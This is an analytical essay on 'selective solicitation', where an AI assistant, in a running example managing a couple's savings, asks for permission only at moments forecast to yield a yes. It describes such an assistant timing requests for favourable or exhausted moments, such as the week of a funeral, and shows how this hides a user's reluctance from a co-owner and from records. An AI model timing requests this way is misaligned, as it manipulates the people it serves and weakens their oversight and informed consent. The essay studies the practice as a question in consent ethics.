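# Selective Solicitation: Asking for Permission Only When a Yes Is Predicted

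## What selective solicitation is and what a permission does

Selective solicitation means asking for permission only at times, of people and in words that the asker predicts will get a yes. Teenagers do this to their parents, and fundraisers do it as part of their job. An AI system with months of its users' messages and past answers to learn from could do it far more systematically, without lying to or pressuring anyone. That makes the practice awkward for the ethics of consent, which covers lies and threats much more thoroughly than the choice of when to ask.

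Suppose a couple, Dana and Luis, share a savings account. Their AI assistant seeks standing permission (a yes that stays in force until someone withdraws it) to invest part of the money. Dana is mostly against the idea, but her view shifts with her mood and the news, and she would agree at about one moment in ten. The assistant can predict these moments. It waits for one, then asks her once, politely and with a true account of the plan and its risks, and she says yes. Assume for now that Luis goes along with whatever Dana decides.

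Most of this is plausible. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reported that the German bank Scalable Capital had opened its platform in August to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which could set up savings plans and place trades at a user's prompt. Users had to approve the trades, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. Dana's permission commits her to more than approving a trade would, because it covers acts that she will never see proposed. Some banks' contracts now treat permission this way. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase, which blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, has also updated its terms, effective January 2027, so that a customer who gives an AI agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's new terms likewise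 treat every transaction that an agent initiates as authorised by the customer.

### The practice and its neighbours

Call the party that wants the permission the asker, and the person whose permission the act requires the holder. An asker practises selective solicitation when four conditions hold:

1. It has forecasts of assent, meaning estimates of the chance that a given request will get a yes.
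2. It asks only where the forecast is high.
3. It treats any yes that it gets as binding, so that the yes settles whether it may act.
4. Each request is free of falsehood and of pressure, where pressure means a threat, insistence, or a cost attached to refusing.

Asking only when a yes is predicted is easy to confuse with merely asking seldom, which there are good reasons to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners through interviews and a follow-up survey, found that time and fatigue affect how closely people watch their AI agents. It recommended making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions designs that minimise how often an agent asks for consent as one practical direction. An assistant built this way might ask Dana one question in a month, as the selective asker does.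 But the selective asker keeps quiet the rest of the time because she would probably say no, whereas this assistant keeps quiet for reasons that don't depend on her likely answer, such as the matter being trivial or Dana being at the wheel.

The condition that a yes must be binding matters as much. Suppose the assistant asked on a favourable evening, treated the yes as one piece of evidence about Dana, and checked again on an unfavourable morning. It would be using forecasts, perhaps well, but it would not be collecting permission only at favourable moments.

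An asker with forecasts can choose when to ask, how to word the request, and whom to ask. Choosing the moment means keeping the same person and wording and waiting for that person's state to change. Choosing the wording means asking Dana on the same evening but describing the plan differently. "Put idle savings to work" and "move savings to where they can lose value" may both be true of the same plan. Choosing the person is possible only where more than one person could give the permission. If either owner's yes would do, the assistant can ask Luis on a day when he is more likely to agree. This choice will come up more often as agents act for households and teams, where group consent and negotiation protocols become necessary, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*. An assistant could make all three choices at once, but an objection to one may not apply to the others. Asking Dana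 on a good evening at least gets Dana's own agreement, while asking Luis could get permission for a plan that Dana would refuse at any hour.

Nagging, deception and acting without asking are all easier to condemn than selective solicitation. Nagging is a form of pressure because repeated requests make refusing tiresome, but Dana hears one polite question. Deception gives the person being asked false beliefs, but Dana's beliefs about the plan are true. An assistant that moved the money without asking would have left her out of the decision altogether.

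Presumed consent is closer to selective solicitation, because it can rest on the same prediction. Doctors invoke it when an unconscious patient needs urgent treatment and nobody can establish her wishes in time, and defenders of opt-out organ donation invoke it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* separates two meanings of the phrase. The first is that the patient presumably has consented, silently. Critics call this a fiction, and they seem to be right, because a person does not agree to donate her organs by failing to carry a card that forbids it. The second is that she would consent if she were able to answer, since most people would and nothing suggests she is an exception. Anyone who relies on this second meaning predicts a yes and acts on it without asking.

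Software can do the same. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents a system that predicts users' permission decisions from the context of the task, their past behaviour and the preferences revealed in their instructions. Its premise is that people grant permissions in a predictable pattern. For example, users become significantly less willing to grant them after an agent has made a mistake. A developer could use such predictions to replace the question, so that the system goes ahead without asking when a yes is likely. A selective asker would instead ask when a yes is likely, and would hold its question back in the week after a mistake.

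An assistant that presumes Dana's consent on a 95 per cent forecast will invest her money against her will about one time in twenty. A selective asker with the same forecast asks her first, hears a no in those cases, and leaves the money where it is. The assistant may not invest until Dana says yes, whether she has refused or has not been asked. The selective asker never acts without a yes, so her money also stays where it is when the assistant doesn't ask.

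When the assistant doesn't ask, Dana loses the chance to refuse, as she would have done at nine moments in ten. A refusal would not have changed what the assistant may do, but it would have put her opposition on record with both Luis and the assistant, and made a further request look more like insistence. An asker who predicts her answers well can avoid ever being refused.

### What a yes does

The consent at issue here is what philosophers call permissive consent, which releases people from duties (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Healey's *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (2018) explains this release in terms of directed duties, which one person owes to another in particular. Someone who breaks a directed duty wrongs the person it is owed to. For example, I may not cut your hair or burn your painting, because you have a claim against me that I refrain. If you give valid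 consent to one of these acts, you cancel the directed duty not to do it that rested on your claim. I then have what Healey calls a directed permission, meaning that I will no longer wrong you by going ahead.

On this account, a yes cancels a particular duty owed to the person who gives it and leaves other duties in place. In one of Healey's examples, X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z that he won't. Y no longer wrongs X by eating it, but he still wrongs Z. In another, the owner of a great painting lets someone destroy it, but destroying it may still be impermissible because of a general duty towards great art that isn't owed to anyone in particular. In a third, a patient consents to either of two procedures, and the surgeon performs one although she believes the other is much more likely to be better for the patient. The surgeon still wrongs the patient, because the consent cancelled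 her duty not to cut without permission but not her duty of care.

Not everyone accepts that consent cancels duties. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, describes accounts on which it only prevents the giver from complaining later about an act that may remain a serious wrong. Six of the accounts she discusses treat consent as removing the obligation itself, so the giver cannot claim that the act wrongs her, although her consent may not be enough to make the act moral. If Dana's yes only prevents her from complaining, then the assistant has picked the one moment in ten at which she would give up her right to complain, and the investment needs some other justification. The view that consent cancels duties is more favourable to the asker. It also fits ordinary dealings better, since a neighbour who borrows a ladder with permission has done nothing that needs excusing. Selective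 solicitation should therefore be judged on that view.

What a yes permits depends on its terms, since people consent to an act under some description. If Dana had agreed to invest €200 that evening, she would have been willing when the investment was made. A standing permission granted at a favourable moment also covers investments made when she would have said no, until she withdraws it. A selective asker therefore does best with standing permissions. Bioethicists have long been wary of something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually frown on blanket consent to whatever the physician thinks fit and prefer that patients decide as treatment goes along. Dana can revoke her permission, but she may have no occasion to do so, and with software the revocation may not take full effect, since another agent further down the line may go on acting as if the permission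 still held.

### When a yes counts

Valid consent is a yes that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the holder. On the usual account, the holder must be competent to make that kind of decision, have adequate information, answer voluntarily, and communicate her yes. A gesture can be enough, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm for a blood test. Some philosophers think consent is a state of mind and need not be communicated, but this dispute does not affect Dana's case, since she both meant her yes and said it.

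Information is the least settled of the four. Nobody can learn every fact about a decision, so medical law has developed three standards for which facts matter. A professional standard requires doctors to disclose what their profession customarily discloses. A reasonable-person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent. An individual standard requires whatever this particular patient would find pertinent, given her own, possibly unusual, idea of a good life. Dana knows the plan, its risks and how to stop it, but she does not know that the assistant had been waiting for this evening. Customary disclosure would hardly include that fact, though Dana might well think it pertinent if she heard it.

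Voluntariness has a narrower meaning than it may seem. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. Medical practice has a stricter standard that covers even unspoken threats, as when a patient fears that her care will suffer if she declines to join her own doctor's study. Bioethicists also discuss offers so attractive that they cloud judgement. The assistant has not threatened Dana or offered her a prize, and she has no reason to fear a threat.

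Predicting Dana's answer does not by itself make it less free, and the argument throughout assumes that people can choose freely even when someone has predicted their choice. Luis can probably guess what Dana will order in a restaurant, and it would be strange if his guess made her choice less free. If it did, consent would be most suspect between people who know each other well.

The conditions can also be met to different degrees. In the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from medicine, a choice can be more or less voluntary or informed, and riskier or more far-reaching acts call for better consent. A yes may therefore lose some of its force without losing all of it. A lapse that would not matter for a €20 purchase might matter for a standing permission over a couple's savings.

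A fuller checklist gives much the same result for Dana. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), a paper on how AI agents could reason about consent, lists nine criteria, including that the consenter acts without coercion, is paying attention, is not under the other party's power, and is not misled by the other party. Dana's yes meets all of these. She might fail the truth criterion, which requires the consenter's beliefs to be true and complete, depending on how much completeness covers. No criterion directly concerns how the asker chose when to ask. Singh notes that the literature on consent mostly looks backwards, as a court would after a violation, and that AI ethics also needs a prospective view, which assesses an agent's decisions about when to obtain consent and act on it. Selective solicitation is one such decision.

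Permissions gathered in this way raise two questions. The first is whether each yes, taken singly, is impaired. That depends on whether selection impairs the holder's information or voluntariness, or counts as manipulation on one of the several accounts of manipulation. The second is whether the pattern of asking can be wrong even if every yes is valid. Healey's surgeon example shows that this is at least coherent, because a person who has given valid consent can still have a complaint based on a separate duty. But the surgeon's duty of care governs what she does after the patient consents. The complaint against Dana's assistant concerns what it did before it got a yes, so anyone making that complaint has to identify a duty that governs asking.

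## How well a yes can be forecast and what a selected yes shows

Neither question matters much in practice unless an asker can tell when a yes is likely. The largest test of forecasting answers to permission requests comes from web browsers, where websites constantly ask and people mostly say no.

### Chrome's quiet prompts

When a website requests permission to send notifications or access a user's location, Google's Chrome browser normally shows a prompt. *Don't Interrupt Me*, which Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2024, describes a model that predicts the user's answer. If the model predicts that the user is very unlikely to agree, Chrome replaces the prompt with a small label in the address bar. The user can still click the label to grant permission.

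The model has few inputs. It uses the type of permission, whether the device is a computer or a phone, and whether the user clicked or typed in the five seconds before the request. It also uses the number of full-size prompts the user saw in the past 28 days and the rounded shares of those prompts that she granted, denied, dismissed and ignored.

Harbach and colleagues evaluated the model on more than 20 million prompts from desktop computers in June 2023. The model assessed 43% of the notification prompts for quieting and quieted 96% of those. Its forecasts of refusal were right more than 99% of the time (precision), and it quieted 96% of all ungranted requests (recall).

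Together, these figures imply that users granted at most about two in a hundred of the requests the model considered, so a rule that always forecast a refusal would have scored about as well. Location requests are a better test. The model quieted 81% of the location prompts it considered, with 99% precision and 83% recall, which implies that users granted very roughly one in eight of the full-size prompts and one in a hundred of the quieted ones. Some of that gap comes from the quieting itself, because people are less likely to grant a request they don't notice. Google had aimed for 95% precision on full-size prompts, and Harbach and colleagues attribute the rise to 99% to the smaller prompt.

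Harbach and colleagues also surveyed about 13,100 users in 156 countries while a quiet prompt was on screen. Of those who rated the quieting, 84% found it at least moderately helpful. But 25% of the users asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request Chrome had just quieted, and only 40% could pick a useful first step for doing so. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's stated intentions differ from their behaviour, which is plausible, but some people may not have known where to click. Only about 1.3% of the people invited took the survey, so the 25% is a loose estimate. Even so, a forecast can match what people do 99% of the time and still miss what a sizeable minority would have wanted.

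Newer versions of Google's forecaster can also use the address of the requesting site, a snapshot of the page and a numerical summary of its text, according to the documentation of Chromium's *Permissions Prediction Service*, part of the open-source code that Chrome is built from.

### Forecasting what one person will answer

An AI agent makes more varied requests than a website and has richer records of the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested its predictor on 7,563 answers from 181 people, who had decided whether an imagined assistant could pass on items such as a passport number to complete a task. A language model saw each person's earlier answers and predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. The second figure is the relevant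 one for an agent that asks selectively, because it can skip the requests where the prediction is uncertain.

With no earlier answers to learn from, accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly worse than guessing yes every time, since participants had allowed 69% of the requests. One to four earlier answers raised accuracy to 77.7%, so most of the model's predictive skill came from the person's own record. The test was also somewhat easier than real life because it kept only "always share" and "never share" answers, while more than half of the answers in the study were "ask me next time". People who answered erratically remained hard to predict, and for one of them the model was right only 49% of the time.

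In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) used the same data for a harder task. Their model forecast which data 51 people would always let an agent share, using only each person's background and attitudes to AI and privacy. It ranked a random yes above a random no 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Background and attitudes alone are therefore a weak basis for choosing when to ask a stranger.

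Studies of opinion surveys give similar results on a larger scale. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's interview and other survey answers to predict answers the researchers had held back. It matched 72.8% of them. Guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two. With the interview alone, the model matched 69.4% of answers, and 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript.

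The same approach failed on games played for real money, in which participants chose, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the group's average choice. Dana's decision is also about money, but sharing money in a game is very different from investing one's savings.

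*Twin-2K-500* (2025), which collected answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, found that people were 81.72% consistent with themselves on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), models that imitate those people reach 71.7%. Averages like these can make a model look better than it is. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires, found that many models had low average error while staying close to what people in general would answer. Such a forecast would tell Dana's assistant how most customers feel about investing, but would be little help in predicting when Dana herself will agree.

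These studies test whether a model can tell one person from another, or one request from another. To choose a moment, an asker has to predict when the same person will answer the same question differently, and a person's profile is the same on Monday as on Thursday. People change about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, which limits what a profile can predict. An asker who waits is hoping to catch one of these changes. Chrome's model comes closest to forecasting moments, since it uses recent behaviour and a click in the last five seconds, but it identifies near-certain refusals, which are much more common than agreement.

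### When the asker runs the forecast

Chrome's forecast also serves a party other than the website that wants the permission. The website decides when to ask, and the browser decides only how prominent the question is. If the model forecasts a refusal, the question is less prominent but still appears. If the model fails to run, Chromium shows the normal prompt. To allow for users who change their minds, Chrome would still show 15 to 30% of prompts at full size even if the model forecast a refusal every time. It also stops using the model for anyone who has seen fewer than four full-size prompts in the past 28 days, so a run of refusals does not make every later prompt less prominent.

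If the website or Dana's assistant runs the same forecast and gets a low number, it doesn't ask at all, so Dana has nothing to click. The effect on the number of permissions also reverses. In an earlier trial that Harbach and colleagues describe, quiet prompts lowered the average grant rate by 3.7% on computers and 5% on Android phones. Google treated that as a drawback to keep small, because the prompts were meant to spare people interruptions. An asker that waits for favourable moments is trying to raise its grant rate.

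AI agents can fall between these cases, because one company may supply both the agent that asks for permission and the software that manages its requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and decisions by a language model, with limited transparency and control. Cui and colleagues propose showing the user a personalised batch of actions that the model expects her to approve, which she can then approve together. This would save her time, but whether this selection serves her depends on what happens to the requests left out. She keeps roughly the control that Chrome gives her if she can look through them and refuse them for good. But if the agent holds them back until their forecasts improve, it is practising selective solicitation.

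### How many refusals a forecast saves

In the earlier example, Dana would agree at one moment in ten (*q* = 0.1). We assume for now that her answers at different moments are independent, so today's answer doesn't help predict tomorrow's. We also assume that the assistant's forecaster flags 90% of the moments when she would say yes and 5% of the moments when she would say no.

Out of 1,000 moments, Dana would agree at 100 and refuse at 900. The forecaster flags 90 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, for a total of 135. A request at a flagged moment therefore has a 90/135, or 0.67, chance of a yes, compared with 0.1 at a random moment. An assistant that asked only at flagged moments would get one refusal for every two yeses, compared with nine refusals for every yes if it asked at every moment.

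Write *h* for the share of yes-moments that the forecaster flags and *f* for the share of no-moments. Then:

refusals per yes = (1 − *q*)/*q* × *f*/*h*

The first factor is the number of refusals per yes under constant asking, and the second is the fraction of that number that remains when the forecaster is used, here one-eighteenth. This fraction doesn't depend on how reluctant the holder is. If Dana agreed at only one moment in a hundred, constant asking would bring 99 refusals per yes, and using the forecaster would cut that to 5.5.

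The forecaster misses a tenth of the favourable moments, but this delays a yes only slightly. If each day counts as one moment, the chance of getting a yes within 30 days is 96% when the assistant asks every day and 94% when it asks only on flagged days.

Both assistants succeed because they can ask again after a refusal, and a single standing permission ends the need to ask. As long as *q* is above zero and the moments are independent, the chance of getting at least one yes approaches certainty as the number of tries grows. Constant asking would therefore work without forecasting, but Dana would find it intolerable, and rules against repeated asking might forbid it.

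Some software menus have the same asymmetry. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* notes that OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can tailor to a purpose, offer an option to always share data but no option to never share it. The study's participants had both options. They chose "always" for 33.8% of all requests and "never" for 10.7%. For financial decisions like Dana's, they chose "always" 22.2% of the time and "never" 16.9%, so a lasting no was about three-quarters as common as a lasting yes.

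### What a yes tells an observer

Luis learns that the assistant asked Dana once and that she agreed. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that she is usually willing to invest, agreeing at nine moments in ten, or rarely willing, agreeing at one in ten. If the assistant had picked its moment at random, her yes would be nine times as probable if she is usually willing as if she is rarely willing (0.9 against 0.1), so Luis should be 90% confident that she is usually willing.

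A yes at a flagged moment is much weaker evidence that Dana is usually willing. If she is rarely willing, she says yes to 67% of requests at flagged moments, as before. If she is usually willing, the forecaster would flag 810 yes-moments and 5 no-moments out of 1,000, so she would say yes to 99.4% of requests. The likelihood ratio is 0.994/0.667, or about 1.5 to 1, so Luis should be only about 60% confident that she is usually willing. With a perfect forecaster, every request would get a yes whether Dana is usually or rarely willing, so her yes would not change Luis's confidence.

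The 90% and 5% that I have assumed for the forecaster would be hard to achieve.

 

The permission predictor in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* predicted a yes for 85.2% of the requests that people allowed and 15.2% of those they denied. It had to distinguish between requests, which is probably easier than distinguishing the moments when one person would say yes from those when they would say no. The table shows what each level of predictive skill would mean for an assistant asking Dana.

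| When the assistant asks | Chance of a yes | Refusals per yes | Odds that a yes gives for "usually willing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every moment | 10% | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| When flagged, with the error rates of *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* | 38% | 1.6 | 2.6 to 1 |
| When flagged, with the assumed 90% and 5% | 67% | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| When flagged by a perfect forecaster | 100% | 0 | 1 to 1 |

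Even the weaker forecaster removes more than four-fifths of the refusals and most of the evidence about how often Dana is willing. With the assumed error rates, a refusal at a flagged moment is strong evidence, because it is about 54 times as probable if Dana is rarely willing as if Dana is usually willing. But the assistant chooses when to ask so that it gets few refusals.

If Luis doesn't know that the assistant chose its moment, he will be 90% confident when the evidence supports only 60%. Company records can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a bank's assistant approaches 1,000 customers in the same way, all as reluctant as Dana, and keeps asking until each has agreed. Its log will contain 1,000 yeses and about 500 refusals, an acceptance rate of two-thirds. If it had asked each customer once, on a random day, it would have got about 100 yeses.

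The assistant's record of when it didn't ask contains the missing evidence. The assistant would predict a yes on about 82% of days if Dana were usually willing, and on about 14% if Dana were rarely willing. If Luis knew that the assistant had started looking that morning and asked the same day, the question and the yes together would favour "usually willing" by 9 to 1, the same as a yes at a random moment. If he knew that it had waited two days before asking, the evidence would favour "rarely willing" by more than 2 to 1. A month of silence followed by a yes would be overwhelming evidence that Dana is mostly against the plan.

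Selection can mislead the asker too. Cui and colleagues distinguish the probability that a user would grant a request from the probability that she grants it given that the system observed her decision. The two are equal if, among users with the same features, whether the system observes a decision is unrelated to what the decision is. Otherwise, their proven limit on the model's error includes the gap between the two, and more data of the same kind does not close it. Their proof also requires every decision to have some minimum chance of being observed. A strict selective asker violates that requirement because it never learns what Dana would have said at an unflagged moment. If she came to like the plan in a way that its model didn't predict, it could keep waiting for no reason. Chrome's full-size prompts reduce this problem by supplying new training examples whatever the forecast. An assistant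 that sometimes asked at random would get the same benefit, and Luis could also learn from the answers what Dana usually thinks.

### If moments are not independent

The repeat surveys partly test the assumption of independence. If Dana drew a fresh answer each time with *q* = 0.1, she would give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). That is close to the 79.5% that Park and colleagues measured over two weeks, so their result is consistent with a population of people like Dana.

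The 79.5% agreement is also consistent with a very different population. If 59% of people never changed their answer and the other 41% tossed a coin each time, they would also repeat themselves 79.5% of the time. Most of the people who refused in that population would never say yes, however long one waited. The comparison is rough because many survey questions have more than two answers. The data do rule out that everyone draws answers at random from the same pool, since agreement then could not exceed the share of the most common answer, which was 59.3%. People evidently have lasting views of their own, but two rounds of questions can't show whether the changed answers were passing moods or changes of mind. A third round would help, since answers that fluctuate around a fixed tendency should agree as often after two months as after two weeks.

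Moods and news also tend to last more than a day. Suppose Dana's willing spells last ten days on average and her unwilling spells ninety, so she is still willing one day in ten. An assistant that asked every day would hear 81 refusals on average before its first yes, instead of nine. One that asked only on flagged days, with the same error rates as before, would hear about four. The first yes comes much later, but forecasting still avoids about 95% of the refusals.

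Longer spells also affect how well a yes predicts later agreement. If the moments were independent, the chance that Dana would still agree the next day would be back at 10%. With ten-day spells, it is 90% the next day and about 13% after a month. Her yes is then good evidence of her attitude to an investment the assistant makes that week, but poor evidence of her attitude to most of the investments a standing permission would cover.

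A refusal may also affect later answers. Before Google introduced its model, Chrome quieted all notification prompts for anyone who had denied three in a row within 28 days, on the assumption that they would keep denying them. If refusing makes Dana more opposed, the selective assistant gains more than calculated, because it avoids those refusals. If repeated questions wear her down instead, the assistant that asks every day will get its yes sooner than calculated, but by pressuring her.

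## Choosing the moment

Waiting for a favourable moment helps an asker only if the holder's answer to the same question changes over time. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein has traced much of this change to what he calls visceral states, such as hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue. These can change what a person wants within hours or even minutes, and people are bad at allowing for them. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give the example of people who finish a huge dinner, announce that they will skip breakfast, and eat the usual breakfast the next morning. Loewenstein calls this failure the hot–cold empathy gap. People in a hot state (hungry, frightened, exhausted) misjudge what they will want once they are calm, and vice versa. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), he says that people keep mispredicting however often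 their states fluctuate.

The gap matters for permission because a holder who gives standing permission is deciding for later times, when her state may differ. Read and van Leeuwen studied a small decision like this. They told 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam that they were giving away snacks and would be back in a week, and asked which snack each person would want then. The options were fruit or junk food, such as chocolate bars and crisps. They asked half the people just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. They told half of each group that they would return just after lunch and the other half that they would return in the late afternoon, which made four groups of 50.

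| State when asked | State when the snack arrives | Chose junk food |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% |
| Fed | Hungry | 56% |
| Hungry | Fed | 44% |
| Fed | Fed | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, choosing more junk food for an afternoon when they would be hungry than for a time when they would have just eaten. But their hunger when asked also mattered. Among people who would get their snack after lunch, 44% chose junk food if they were hungry when asked, compared with 26% if they were not. The time of asking made this 18-point difference even though it had no bearing on what they would want a week later. Time of day was a proxy for hunger, so tiredness may explain part of the effect, but an asker that picks the hour can use the effect whatever its cause.

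It is less clear whether such states affect decisions about money. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes a study that tested people after a ten-hour fast and after a meal, and reports that hunger affects choices about things other than food. But in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (2016), emotionally arousing pictures had a negligible effect on people's impatience and on the risks they took to avoid losses, and only a modest effect on the risks they took for gains. Pictures are a mild stimulus, so this result is weak evidence about how Dana would decide after a sleepless night. But it suggests that a passing mood may shift her view of an investment less than Loewenstein's examples imply.

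### How much timing changes a yes

The most direct test of when to ask for permission comes from phone apps, which can ask for access to the camera or contacts either when the app opens or when the user reaches the feature that needs it. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) tested both timings, each with and without a sentence giving the reason for the request. The study used 30 mock-up apps, each built in all four versions, and recruited 473 people online. Each person used four apps, one in each version, and was asked after each app whether they would grant the request.

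People granted 74% of requests made on opening without an explanation, and 92% of requests made in context with an explanation. Asking in context multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.48, and giving an explanation multiplied them by 2.73. These ratios imply that asking in context alone would raise the grant rate from 74% to about 81%, and an explanation alone would raise it to about 89%, so the gain from timing is about half the gain from explaining.

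Some of the timing effect is innocent. When there was no explanation, people felt better informed if the request came in context, presumably because the screen showed them what the permission was for. When there was an explanation, timing didn't make them feel better informed, but in the model that best fitted their decisions, it still affected the odds of a yes as much as it did without one. Asking in context therefore won some agreement without improving understanding, and Elbitar and colleagues conclude that it primarily benefits developers. Participants were responding to mock-ups, so they risked no data. The study also didn't tailor the timing to each person, as an asker with forecasts would.

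Agents can already find such moments during someone's work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of an AI coding assistant, developers took up 52% of the suggestions that came as they saved a finished piece of work, and 31% of those that came just after they had turned down an edit. *Assistance or Disruption* (2025) found a similar spread: users engaged with 53% of the assistant's interventions overall and 73% of those that followed a change of several lines. Taking up a suggestion commits a developer to much less than granting a permission does, so these rates probably don't carry over to Dana. But they show that easily observed signals, including a recent refusal, can separate good moments from bad ones.

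The effects are much larger when the holder is impaired. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, had students do computer tasks in a laboratory after warning them that pressing one key would destroy the study's data. In the last session, some students slept in the laboratory and others stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked them all to sign a summary of their activities that falsely said they had pressed the key. After one request, 50% of the sleepless students signed, compared with 18% of the rested ones, according to UC Irvine's *Sleep deprivation one reason people give false confessions*. After the researchers urged them to sign, the shares rose to 68% and 39%.

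So sleepless students were more likely to sign after one request (50%) than rested students were after urging (39%). If that held for permissions, a rule that banned pressure but let the asker choose a sleepless morning would leave the stronger method available. It may not hold, because signing a false statement differs from giving permission and a whole night without sleep is an extreme condition. In *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) call the experimental evidence preliminary and say nobody has yet established how much fatigue it takes to have this effect. They also report two findings that bear on Dana. Tired people have limited insight into how impaired they are, so she might not know to say "ask me tomorrow". Sleep-deprived people who place bets also become less sensitive to risk and lose more money.

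### Weak, clear and neutral moments

Dana would say yes at one moment in ten, and a particular moment might be one of them for at least three reasons.

The moment chosen could be one when the person asked is vulnerable. Her father's funeral was on Monday, and she has slept four hours a night since. She gets the question on Thursday, along with a dozen forms from the bank and the undertaker, and agrees to it as she would to almost anything that made the pile smaller.

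The chosen moment could be one when she is thinking clearly. On a Sunday morning, rested and with time to spare, she has gone through the year's statements and noticed how little interest the savings earn. She reads the plan twice and agrees. On most other days she would refuse because she is busy and refusing takes no thought.

Or it could be a neutral moment, on a Wednesday evening when she is neither tired nor unusually attentive. She has always liked the plan and disliked the risk, and which matters more to her depends on the headlines and her mood. Tonight the plan's attraction outweighs the risk, but by Friday it no longer will.

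A forecaster trained only on yeses and noes is not trained to distinguish these moments. It may even favour the weak ones, because exhaustion leaves traces that a change of mood does not. Suppose Dana is exhausted at 5% of moments and would say yes at half of those, roughly the rate at which the sleepless students signed. If her overall rate is one in ten, she would say yes at about 8% of the remaining moments, and a quarter of her yes-moments would be moments of exhaustion. A forecaster that could detect only her tiredness, for instance from messages she sends at three in the morning, would time every request for when she is exhausted.

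Dana's yes is clearly suspect in the weak moment, but there is a good argument that it is sound in the other two. Consent usually requires that the person be competent, informed and acting voluntarily when she answers. Dana meets these conditions better than usual on the Sunday and as well as usual on the Wednesday. Suppose a second assistant asks every customer on a fixed date, which happens to be that Wednesday. Dana would hear the same words, weigh the same considerations and give the same yes, and nobody would question it. The first assistant's forecast changed nothing about Dana, so it is hard to see how it could make her yes worse.

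The same comparison applies to asking when Dana is vulnerable. An assistant whose fixed date fell in the week of the funeral by bad luck would also get weak consent, because Dana would be exhausted. An assistant that deliberately chose that week would be more blameworthy.

Someone who objects to the Wednesday request can accept that Dana's reasons are the same whichever assistant asks, and still point out that she has those reasons on the evenings when she would refuse. Her reasons therefore explain why she was able to say yes, but not why the assistant got a yes instead of a no. An assistant that asks on a fixed date gets a yes by chance, and nine times in ten it would have been refused. An assistant that uses the forecast gets a yes because it chose the evening, since it would have waited for another one if she had been leaning towards no.

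The objection is right about why the person said yes, but people often say yes because of when they were asked, and the decision is still their own. If a neighbour waits until Dana has had her coffee before asking to borrow her car, and she agrees, she has still chosen to lend it. The objection is stronger against a standing permission, because a yes given that evening also covers later evenings when the same reasons would not have persuaded the person.

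### Which state speaks for Dana

If Dana's answers at different moments conflict, an asker could take her view to be what she says when asked, what she would say at most moments, or what she would say after rest and reflection.

In ordinary dealings, we go by what a person wants at the time. Anyone can observe this, and it leaves the decision with Dana rather than with someone else's theory of what she wants. It also respects changes of mind. If someone hesitates over a job offer for nine days and accepts on the tenth, she has accepted it, and her employer doesn't have to weigh the earlier hesitation against her answer. But she chose when to answer, whereas Dana's assistant chose to ask Dana on the Wednesday.

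Following the usual will would protect her from that, because no choice of moment can change what she would say at most moments. But this standard gives every moment equal weight, and it isn't obvious why the most common answer should win. When Read and van Leeuwen came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. About seven in ten of those who had planned to eat fruit now took junk food, and only about one in twenty of the others switched to fruit. If a person's real view is whatever she would say most often with the chocolate in front of her, then the plan to eat fruit was never really hers, which seems wrong. Following the usual will would also mean discarding Dana's considered yes on the Sunday in favour of nine hurried refusals.

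Judging by the reflective will gives better verdicts in both cases, because the Sunday answer then counts for more than the hurried refusals and the answer in the week of the funeral counts for less. But nobody can observe the reflective will directly, and an assistant that claimed to know what Dana would decide on reflection, and acted on that, would be presuming her consent. Reflection might also fail to settle the Wednesday case, because Dana isn't overlooking anything and may still be undecided after more thought.

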